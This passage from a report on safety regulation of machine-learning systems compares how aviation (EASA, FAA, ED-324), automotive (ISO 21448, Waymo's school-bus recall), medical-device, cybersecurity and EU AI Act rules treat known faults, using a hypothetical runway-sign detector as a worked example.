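Even if a repair made the network as reliable in low sun as it is in other conditions, the brake would not be acceptable. The network would still miss about 0.3 signs in 10,000. That is well within the limit for the alert, but it is three missed signs per 100,000 flight hours, which is three times the limit for the brake. The monitor has the same problem, because the 99.9% figure assumes that the network never fails outside low sun.

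| | Pilot alert | Automatic brake |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a missed sign | Minor | Major (assumed) |
| Class of the low-sun fault | Functional | Significant |
| May it stay without mitigation or justification? | Yes | No |
| Limit on missed signs | 2 per 10,000 signs | 1 per 100,000 flight hours |
| Missed signs with the fault | 100 per 10,000 signs | 1,000 per 100,000 flight hours |
| Missed signs after a perfect repair | 0.3 per 10,000 signs | 3 per 100,000 flight hours |

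A supplier might sell the same detector for both uses. If a fault could be functional in one aircraft and significant in another, EASA expects the supplier to classify it as significant. The manufacturer of an aircraft that uses only the alert can then lower the classification. EASA gives a similar example in which an engine's loss of thrust counts as minor for the engine but may be worse for the aircraft.

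### Learning assurance

Conventional certification relies on *development assurance*, the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. EASA has extended this idea to machine learning as *learning assurance*. The agency's definition, quoted in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), also requires confidence that errors in the learning process have been "identified and corrected", but adds that the model must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance". The model must also perform well on inputs it was not trained on (generalise) and be robust to disturbances.

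The definition therefore draws on both policies, but its "errors" are mistakes in the learning process, not individual wrong outputs. Collecting too few photographs of low sun counts as an error, but a missed sign in clear weather with no identifiable cause does not. Under the definition, the purpose of correcting errors is to make the model satisfy its requirements. This could be read strictly, as requiring the developer to correct every mistake that anyone finds, or leniently, as allowing the developer to stop once performance is high enough.

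The more detailed objectives in EASA's concept papers do not settle the matter, but they do show what evidence the agency expects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must:

- check that the data are complete, correctly labelled and suited to the operational domain;
- keep records that connect each version of the model to its data and training, so that engineers can trace the cause of an anomaly;
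- measure performance on independent data that reflect operational conditions;
- give a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs;
- show that converting the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer does not degrade it.

The first two items help a developer find and repair faults. The measurement and the bound support the quantitative policy. The last item matters for both repair and the quantitative policy, because a successful repair or a measured failure rate is of little use if the version on the aircraft behaves differently.

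It is not yet clear how developers can meet all of these objectives. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to look for concrete methods. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the project's final report, by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

### Correct models with accepted errors

Learning assurance is also central to the first international aviation standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE (as ED-324) and SAE International (as ARP6983) are writing together. The standard covers the *machine-learning constituent*, meaning one or more models and the data processing they need to run.

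In slides on a 2025 draft, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either "correct" or "incorrect", and only the supporting hardware as something that fails at random. A model must be correct to qualify for use, though it may still have open problem reports. They also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

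These statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements, and the requirements allow a certain rate of wrong outputs. A correct model can then still have errors to accept, and scattered errors within the permitted rate are not problems to report.

On this reading, the wording of the requirement can decide whether a known fault counts as a problem at all. Compare two possible requirements for the sign detector's network:

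1. The network misses no more than 10% of images of signs in the operational domain.
2. The network misses no more than 10% of images in any listed combination of light and surface.

With the low-sun fault, the network misses 10% of images on average and 90% in low sun on wet tarmac. It meets requirement 1, so a developer could argue that it is correct and there is nothing to report, but it clearly violates requirement 2. An authority that wants to see known faults should therefore examine the requirements before the list of open problems. EASA similarly suggests that authorities ask, among other questions, whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

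The committee's documents describe models inconsistently. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the joint committee, calls AI systems "fundamentally non-deterministic", unlike other aircraft software. This is wrong for the frozen models that the draft covers, and the slides are more accurate on this point.

### The FAA's approach and the Collins cruise-level function

The FAA has been more interested in individual projects than in a general standard. When an applicant proposes something that existing rules do not cover, the two use an *issue paper* to agree on the evidence needed. The FAA wants to start with low-criticality functions and with models that do not change in service.

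Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, used this process for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. A conventional algorithm can calculate the recommendation but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The company chose a function at assurance level D, because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe the case.

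Collins first gave the FAA a paper describing the network's design, purpose and intended operating conditions, its training data and procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the airworthiness rules for several kinds of equipment. The network had to meet the usual requirements even though it was only a small part of a larger program.

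The case shows that existing rules can accommodate a neural network, but it was easier than the sign detector. The original algorithm presumably gives Collins the right answer for any test input, so the company can check the network against it on as many inputs as it likes, whereas nobody has an algorithm that finds no-entry signs in every possible image.

The FAA has also objected that the draft standard focuses mainly on the development process and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry, the agency listed characteristics that an applicant should specify and demonstrate for each model. They include how closely its outputs match the expected ones, its expected error in use, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small input changes, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

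Most of this evidence is quantitative, though the demand for complete data would also help reveal the low-sun fault. As Bezzecchi and colleagues report, the FAA defines "intended behaviour" to include any output for an input within the model's operational domain, and "unintended behaviour" as what the model does outside it. If low sun is within the domain, a missed sign there would be intended behaviour with a large error, so a list of unintended behaviours would leave out the detector's most serious known fault.

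### Why levels A and B remain closed

EASA initially accepts learned components only at level C or below, and only if developers train them offline on labelled examples. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of operational experience and accepted assurance methods. The draft standard also goes no higher than level C, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for the two levels above it. In its slides, the committee describes the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

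The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or trace their processing. Taken literally, that could exclude the sign detector even if it only issued alerts.

The eliminative policy lacks proof that the search for faults was thorough. Reviewers of conventional software can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They also measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that the tests have run, because untested code may contain a mistake. Neither check works on a neural network. Its weights do not correspond to individual requirements, and every input passes through the whole network, so a single test can produce 100% coverage even if no one has tested the network in low sun.

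An applicant at level A or B could repair every known fault without being able to show that it had found nearly all the faults. Formal verification can provide that evidence only where engineers can state exactly what the output should be for every input.

Tests are not large enough to support the quantitative policy, since confirming even the limit for hazardous failures takes 46 million failure-free flight hours. The general-purpose bounds from learning theory that EASA encourages require even more data. With Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai used for the sign detector, an applicant would need about 380 trillion independent samples to determine an error rate to within one in 10 million.

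### What could open the higher levels

The best candidates are functions with a trusted reference that gives the correct answer for every input. In the hybrid ACAS Xu design, for example, the lookup table is the reference. Verifying a network against such a reference gives strong eliminative evidence without a failure rate. Regulators would still have to accept the verification tools, some of which have given wrong results. A network that replaces a slow but well-defined calculation might also qualify, but one that interprets camera images would not.

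Containing a model's faults could offer another route if regulators gave credit for it. An applicant might combine a learned detector with an independent conventional channel, then argue that the detector needs only level C because its failure alone cannot cause a hazardous event. EASA does not currently allow applicants to assume a lower level for a learned part on the grounds that it belongs to a larger system. The part must meet the full requirements of its assigned level. This rule is cautious, but it gives developers less reason to add the second channel that would make a model's faults harmless.

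The third possibility is experience in service, which the FAA hopes to gain first in lower-risk settings such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. A network could also run on airliners in a less critical role. If 10,000 aircraft with the same network each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would complete 46 million hours in about 18 months. This would support a claim at level B if no hazardous failure occurred and the conditions matched the proposed use. Level A would take about 150 years, so service experience alone cannot support a claim at that level.

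Fixing known faults interferes with collecting evidence for certification, because each retraining normally restarts the count of flight hours. If the developer retrained the network once a year to remove newly discovered faults, no version would fly more than 30 million hours, too few to complete the evidence for level B. Leaving the network unchanged would let the hours accumulate but expose passengers to faults that the developer knew how to fix. A regulator could reduce this conflict by accepting some evidence from the previous version when the developer can prove that a repair affected only a small set of inputs, but methods for provable repair do not yet offer that assurance for image networks.

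### Where the rules stand

As of December 2026, ED-324 is still a draft. A first SAE International ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE held a consultation in August and September 2025. The two organizations had planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but EUROCAE's target is now 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked examples and a report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

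EASA's own rules are at an earlier stage. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, meant to meet the EU AI Act's requirements, and applies to Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale of automation. EASA explains in Halldale's article that the framework initially limits how critical AI systems can be and does not allow them to learn in service. Developers may update a model only through a controlled and documented change.

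Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic management. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but it had not appeared when Ryan wrote.

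On 3 June 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and Level 3 automation. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. In early December, its *More information on the concept paper consultation* still described the paper as a proposal.

Until these documents are final, an applicant must agree with the authority on what evidence to provide for each project. In Europe, EASA offers the previous issue of the concept paper as a basis, but stresses that it is not definitive guidance. In the United States, applicants use issue papers, as Collins did. The developer of the sign detector would therefore have to negotiate the permitted failure rate and the treatment of the low-sun fault, and the two agencies might give different answers.

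## Rules for cars, medical devices and connected products

Aviation regulators can approve a system with a serious open problem report if the applicant mitigates or justifies the fault. Makers of cars, medical devices and connected products follow different rules, some of which are stricter about known faults.

### Known and unknown scenarios in cars

A driverless car can behave dangerously even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the international standard for this kind of danger. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits in performance. If the sign detector were part of a car, its low-sun fault would be a functional insufficiency.

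The standard divides driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. For example, a driverless car may meet a stopped school bus with flashing lights. If the developers have tested this and the car waits, the scenario is known and safe. If they have tested it and the car drives on, the scenario is known and hazardous. If the car would drive past an unusual type of school bus that nobody thought to test, that scenario is unknown and hazardous.

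ISO deals with known and unknown scenarios in separate chapters. The chapter on known scenarios covers tests of the sensors, the planning software, the controls that move the car and the complete system. It ends with an evaluation of the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios. If that risk is too high, the developers can improve the function or restrict where and when the car may use it.

Developers can't write tests for scenarios nobody has imagined, so they search for unknown scenarios, for example with long drives on representative routes or simulations with random variations. They then need a statistical argument that the remaining unknown scenarios are rare enough. When the search finds a hazardous scenario, it becomes a known one, and the developers must evaluate it individually.

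ISO 21448 requires more work on a known fault than on an unknown one, but it allows a hazardous scenario to remain if its risk is acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, adapts this approach to machine learning by adding requirements for the data used to train and test a model, for analysing how the model's errors could cause harm, and for monitoring the model after release. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) cite it to support the claims that a developer needs a coherent safety argument, not just a collection of test results, and that the argument should cover both the finished product and the process that produced it.

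Neither document gives a number for acceptable risk. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), United Nations and EU rules for automated cars also define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and both use human driving as the baseline. The EU rules mention net accident statistics as an example, but the review finds it unclear how developers should address anything those statistics leave out. One such omission became important when Waymo's driverless taxis began passing stopped school buses.

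### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the areas where its cars drive most.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
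| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |

These figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo produced the figures itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the road-safety agency, NHTSA, and publishes the list so that others can repeat the analysis. It concedes that no perfect comparison exists. For example, police records miss many human crashes, and Waymo corrects for this only in the any-injury comparison. The other comparisons therefore probably make human drivers look safer than they are.

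The record is much stronger evidence than the few million miles available when Koopman and Widen criticised early claims about driverless cars. But it covers many versions of the software and counts only crashes, so it omits incidents such as a car illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone. Streetsblog NYC's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) criticises another safety report for the same omission.

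### The fault and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around it while students were getting off. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

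Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that keeps the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

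The August release caused what this report calls a regression. A feature that had apparently been harmless became dangerous when a different part of the software changed. In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, Peña (2026) says that Waymo issues no software update without a review that has twelve methods and three levels of approval. If the August release went through this review, the review did not catch the fault.

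Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October, the company decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next regular release, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, then decided to recall the cars anyway. The company filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the repair. A software recall does not require cars to return to a workshop.

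In a memo of 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. Waymo disagreed with the demand, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. It later responded differently to its flooded-road fault, restricting operations while it worked on a repair.

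### What happened after the repair

The Austin memo lists five more violations after 5 November, although some of the cars involved may not yet have had the new software. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026, School Transportation News reported 24 violations in Austin overall.

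The repair may have removed one fault and left others. The recall report filed with NHTSA links 12 citations to the fault it describes, but the district had already documented 19 violations. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the cars on video did not visibly stop or even slow down. If those cars never waited for the bus, they cannot have driven on because the software treated them as blocking the bus.

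An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

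Having the car ask a person when its software was unsure was a form of containment, but it failed because the person made a mistake. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the repair was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete.

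The repair may still have had some effect. The original fault was widespread on the roads for only about two months before the repair, and the later period is much longer. If there were ten violations in the first two months and twelve in the next six, most would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 60%. The later violations do show that the repair did not eliminate the dangerous behaviour, and the agency will also look for the causes.

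Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and districts without cameras on their buses record few violations. The NTSB investigation, which opened in January 2026, is likely to take longer. Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the opening (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

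### Why good averages may not excuse the fault

Koopman proposes that a robotaxi must be no more dangerous than a careful, competent human driver in any kind of situation, though it need not be perfect. For example, a careful driver stops for a school bus and waits. If a robotaxi cannot do this reliably, the company should exclude that situation from its operational domain until it can.

A human driver who passes a school bus gets a ticket even after years without a crash, and it is no defence that no child was hit. In Austin, about 98% of drivers ticketed for this in one school term did not receive a second such ticket. Koopman argues that a person with dozens of violations would probably have lost their licence, but Waymo's software faced no visible penalty from the state.

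The second argument is that most of Waymo's miles come from earlier software, so they provide little evidence about a behaviour that a new release introduced. This is a good reason not to use the total mileage to predict how the latest version handles school buses, but a weaker reason to discount the whole crash record, since crash rates stayed low through many releases.

Koopman also estimates that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses, perhaps by a factor of ten. The 24 violations came from a fleet of about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with about one per 100 for human drivers. But a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles imply 1,000 miles per car a week. If a private car covers 220 miles a week, the difference per mile is less than threefold. Violations per encounter with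 a stopped bus would be a better measure than violations per car or per mile, because cars that drive near schools when buses are running meet more of them.

### The case for judging by net safety

A reader who commented on Koopman's second article asked whether cars that are less safe in a few rare situations are worth accepting if they cause far fewer deaths and injuries overall. Human drivers are also a poor standard around school buses. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Blad also quotes Peña's claim that Waymo's cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week more safely than people do.

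Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the downside of meeting the Austin district's demand. The requested hours add up to about 24% of a school week. If 200 cars each drive 1,000 miles a week, spread evenly over the week, pausing service during those hours for a 36-week school year would remove about 1.75 million miles. The estimate assumes that average human drivers would cover those miles instead.

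| | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo in Austin, per million miles | Extra crashes from the stand-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.25 | 0.52 | 4.8 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.3 |

Against this, the stand-down would have prevented about 48 illegal passes a year, twice the number recorded in the first half of the school year. It would have reduced serious injuries only if each pass had more than a 1 in 160 chance of causing one. At that rate, the 42 million illegal passes American drivers make a year would seriously injure about 260,000 people, which is implausible.

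The estimate favours letting the cars drive, but it rests on several assumptions. For instance, some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and a rate of 0.00 over 21 million miles in Austin does not mean there is no risk. The violations provide almost no evidence about how dangerous they are. With 95% confidence, twenty-four passes without a collision show only that the chance of a collision is below about 12% per pass.

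The same reasoning does not excuse Waymo from less disruptive precautions. Koopman suggests avoiding scheduled bus stops, using the tracking app that Austin's schools have had since 2016, or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The last measure would have kept the car waiting on 12 January without anyone having to answer its query. These measures would give up almost none of the safety benefit, because a passenger whose car waits or takes another street is still in a Waymo car.

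The crash record is therefore a good reason to keep the service running, but not to let its cars drive past school buses. Koopman and Widen find a similar gap in an earlier industry white paper, which did not clearly connect its goal of showing a "positive risk balance" (fewer crashes than an average human driver) to its own definition of safety. The combined criteria described earlier avoid this problem because they require reasonable repairs even when the average is good.

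NHTSA already acts on such behaviour before anyone is hurt. It told Waymo in a letter that it was acting because unexpected driving, or a failure to obey school-bus laws, may increase the risk of a crash. NHTSA says it is also investigating a separate event on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. The child ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle and had minor injuries. Waymo says that its car braked to under 6 miles per hour, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. A car can therefore react better than a person to a sudden danger but be worse at following a simple traffic rule, and a single average of its performance would hide that difference.

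### Medical devices and the list of remaining anomalies

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to document any known remaining anomalies before they release the software. It defines an *anomaly* as any condition that differs from what people would expect based on the requirements, other documents or users' experience.

How much more it must do depends on the software's safety class. As amended in 2015, the standard has three:

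| Class | Worst harm to which the software could contribute | Duty for remaining anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | List them |
| B | Non-serious injury | List them and show that they do not contribute to an unacceptable risk |
| C | Serious injury or death | The same as for class B |

When choosing the class, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail, so it cannot justify a lower class by arguing that failures are rare. The standard does let it count safeguards outside the software, such as a mechanical valve that limits the dose from an infusion pump.

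In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks to see a similar list. Its 2023 guidance on software in premarket submissions recommends that the manufacturer provide, for each unresolved anomaly:

- a description of the problem, how someone discovered it and, where possible, its root cause;
- an evaluation of its effect on safety and effectiveness, including how it might affect the people who use the device;
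- a reason, based on risk, for not correcting it.

Unlike the strict eliminative policy, the last item requires the manufacturer to show only that leaving the anomaly in is acceptable, not that it cannot fix the anomaly.

The list works well for ordinary software, where engineers can point to a button that does not respond or a date in the wrong format, but it is harder to apply to a learned model. A hypothetical program for detecting bleeding in brain scans might find 92% of cases overall but only 70% in patients with a metal implant. The manufacturer could record this as an anomaly, or describe it as a limit on the program's performance and leave it off the list. As with the sign detector, the choice may depend on how the requirement is worded.

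### Performance limits and planned updates in AI devices

That choice matters less under the FDA's guidance on AI devices, because the FDA asks about performance limits directly. In a January 2025 draft, it recommends that manufacturers report results for relevant patient groups, with confidence intervals, and tell users about the model's known limitations. The FDA's guidance documents are recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another way to comply with the law.

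Confidence intervals matter because such groups are often small. If the 70% comes from the program getting 28 of 40 scans with metal implants right, its true accuracy on such scans could be between about 53% and 83%. A warning that gives only the 70% figure would suggest more certainty than the test supports. The manufacturer may need more scans even to describe the fault properly.

Disclosure helps a radiologist who can look more carefully at scans with implants. It is less useful if the program decides which scans a hospital reads first, because a scan with a missed bleed might wait in the queue.

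A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve future repairs in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, it describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

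For the brain-scan program, the plan might allow retraining with more scans of patients who have implants. It could require the new version to find at least 85% of bleeds in this group, and the share found in any other group to fall by no more than one percentage point. The test scans would have to be separate from the training data. If the new version failed, the manufacturer would record the failure and keep the old version in use.

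Such a plan requires the manufacturer to define an acceptable regression before it sees the results, so it cannot quietly relax the limit to get a repair through. The plan also reduces the cost of fixing a fault after release, which might otherwise discourage the company. But the first version must be safe and effective enough by itself, because a promise to improve it protects nobody in the meantime. The plan permits the repair but does not require the manufacturer to make it.

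### Known vulnerabilities in connected products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to a policy of eliminating known faults. It covers products with digital elements that connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to factory robots. It requires these products to have no "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when manufacturers place them on the market.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. It counts as exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively under practical operating conditions, so a weakness that can be used only in a laboratory, or that is in code the product never runs, may remain. The manufacturer must base its judgement of whether a vulnerability is exploitable on a cybersecurity risk assessment.

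The requirement does not set an acceptable failure rate, because an attacker can make a rare condition occur as often as they like. Unlike the strict eliminative policy, it makes no exception for faults that nobody can fix. A product with an exploitable vulnerability that nobody can fix should stay off the market unless the manufacturer can make the vulnerability impractical to exploit, for example by removing the affected function.

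After the sale, manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities "without delay", taking into account the risks they pose. Under European Commission guidance from July 2026, the timing of a fix depends on the risk. Suppose the maker of a factory robot learns of two vulnerabilities. The first lets anyone on the internet switch off the robot's ability to detect people. The second lets someone who has opened the robot's case read its maintenance log. The maker should fix the first as an emergency, but could reasonably leave the second until a regular update.

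This flexibility is useful because a rushed update can cause a regression. If the robot's maker retrains a model overnight to stop one attack, it may not have time to check whether the robot still recognises people in ordinary conditions. A temporary measure, such as disconnecting the robot from the internet, could reduce the risk while the maker tests the update.

The Act requires manufacturers to test their products regularly and keep a list of the software components inside, to stop them from avoiding the duty by not looking for vulnerabilities. Its demands also grow as people get better at finding them, because each discovery makes another weakness known even though the product has not changed.

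The Act's definitions could cover some faults in learned models. If a printed pattern on a jacket reliably makes the robot ignore its wearer, an attacker could use this under practical conditions. A tendency to miss people in dim light is less clearly a vulnerability, even if it is more likely to injure someone. If it doesn't count as one, the Act would treat a fault that allows deliberate harm more strictly than one that causes accidents, and the maker would need other safety rules to decide what to do about the dim-light fault.

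Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, including the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities. The duty to report began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Medical devices, type-approved cars and certified aviation equipment fall outside the Act because they have their own rules.

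### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act combines both policies. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify risks, take measures against them and test the result. High-risk systems include AI used in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

One part of the article follows the eliminative policy by putting repair first, containment second and warnings last. Providers must eliminate or reduce identified risks "in as far as technically feasible" through the system's design and development. They must add suitable controls for risks they cannot eliminate, and give users the information they need.

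Another part follows the quantitative policy. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Providers must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand. The article does not specify values for these thresholds.

A provider has to satisfy both parts. In the brain-scan example, the provider would have to retrain the program on scans with implants if this is feasible, even if the overall risk were already acceptable. Even successful retraining would not be enough if the program still missed too many bleeds. The risk from each hazard has to be acceptable, so good results for other patients could not make up for a dangerous weakness in patients with implants.

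The phrase "technically feasible" may be stricter than the British test of reasonable practicability, because it does not mention cost. Read literally, it could require a company to spend millions to remove a tiny risk. That reading is less likely because the article lets providers reduce a risk instead of eliminating it, and covers only risks that they can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Courts and regulators will have to decide how much cost should count.

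EU medical device law similarly requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, but defines this as reducing them as far as possible without harming the balance of benefit and risk. This definition covers regression, since a manufacturer need not make a repair that would harm more patients than it helps. The AI Act has no such definition, although a change that raises the overall risk is hard to describe as reducing risk.

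As originally adopted, the Act applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to the sensitive uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. EU legislators have since agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 9 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, the Act requires the Commission to take its requirements into account when writing the rules for those industries, which is why EASA is preparing its own rules.

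### How the rules compare

The table sets out when each rule applies to a known fault and what the rule permits.

| Rule | Trigger | What must be fixed | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (cars) | A known scenario in which the car behaves dangerously | Enough to make the remaining risk acceptable | Known hazardous scenarios with acceptable risk |
| US vehicle recall | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety | The defect, in all affected vehicles | Weaknesses that do not amount to a safety defect |
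| IEC 62304 (medical software) | A known anomaly at release | In classes B and C, anomalies that contribute to an unacceptable risk | Listed anomalies, with an evaluation in classes B and C |
| FDA submission | An unresolved anomaly or a known limit on performance | Anything that prevents the device from being safe and effective | Anomalies with a risk-based reason, and limits that users know about |
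| Cyber Resilience Act | A known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in practice | The vulnerability, before sale; after sale, without delay and according to risk | Weaknesses that are impractical to exploit |
| AI Act, Article 9 | A risk that the provider of a high-risk system has identified | The risk, as far as technically feasible | Risk that is acceptable for each hazard and overall |
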